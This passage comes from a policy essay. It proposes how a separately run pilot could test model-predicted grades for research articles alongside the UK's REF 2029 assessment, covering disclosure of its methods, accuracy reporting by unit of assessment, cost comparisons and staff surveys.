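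Researchers within a field may also disagree about whether to consent. Most physicists might support using predictions, while a minority in a less-cited speciality might expect to lose from them. A majority vote of the sub-panel would not protect that minority, so the panel would need to show separate results for its main specialities and keep reading the articles in any speciality where the model did badly.

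### What a pilot would have to publish

The ban, as Salmon describes it, applies to panel members. A separate research team could still run a pilot alongside REF 2029 if the funding bodies agreed and the team kept its predictions from the panels. The funding bodies would have to decide soon, because the main panels prepare for the assessment in 2027 and universities submit in November 2028. Panels and universities should both know beforehand that researchers will use the articles and keep the grades.

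Before grading starts, the pilot team would publish its method, the version of each model, and any contracts or financial links with suppliers. The funding bodies would name the people who will decide what happens afterwards and state which results would rule out further use, such as accuracy that is too low in a field or a loss that is too large for high-scoring departments.

At the end, the team would report the models' accuracy in every UoA, how many data errors universities found, and how many predictions changed after the team corrected them. It would also compare the reading time saved with the full cost of the system, including staff, computing, audits and handling complaints.

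Universities would want to know how their own results would have changed. The team could publish each large department's total under both methods, but it would have to combine small departments, because their separate totals might reveal individual grades.

The team should survey a random sample of staff, after they have seen these results, to find out whether researchers accept the system. It should report the response rate and break down the answers by field, seniority and type of university. It should ask respondents about a specific proposal, such as using a model that grades a tenth of chemistry articles with 85% accuracy and saves a stated sum. If opposition were still as strong as in 2025, it would be much harder to attribute to unfamiliarity with the tools.

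The funding bodies should commit to their conditions before anyone sees the figures for individual universities. Once those figures are public, each vice-chancellor will know whether their university would gain or lose, and it will be hard to tell an objection to the method from an objection to the result.
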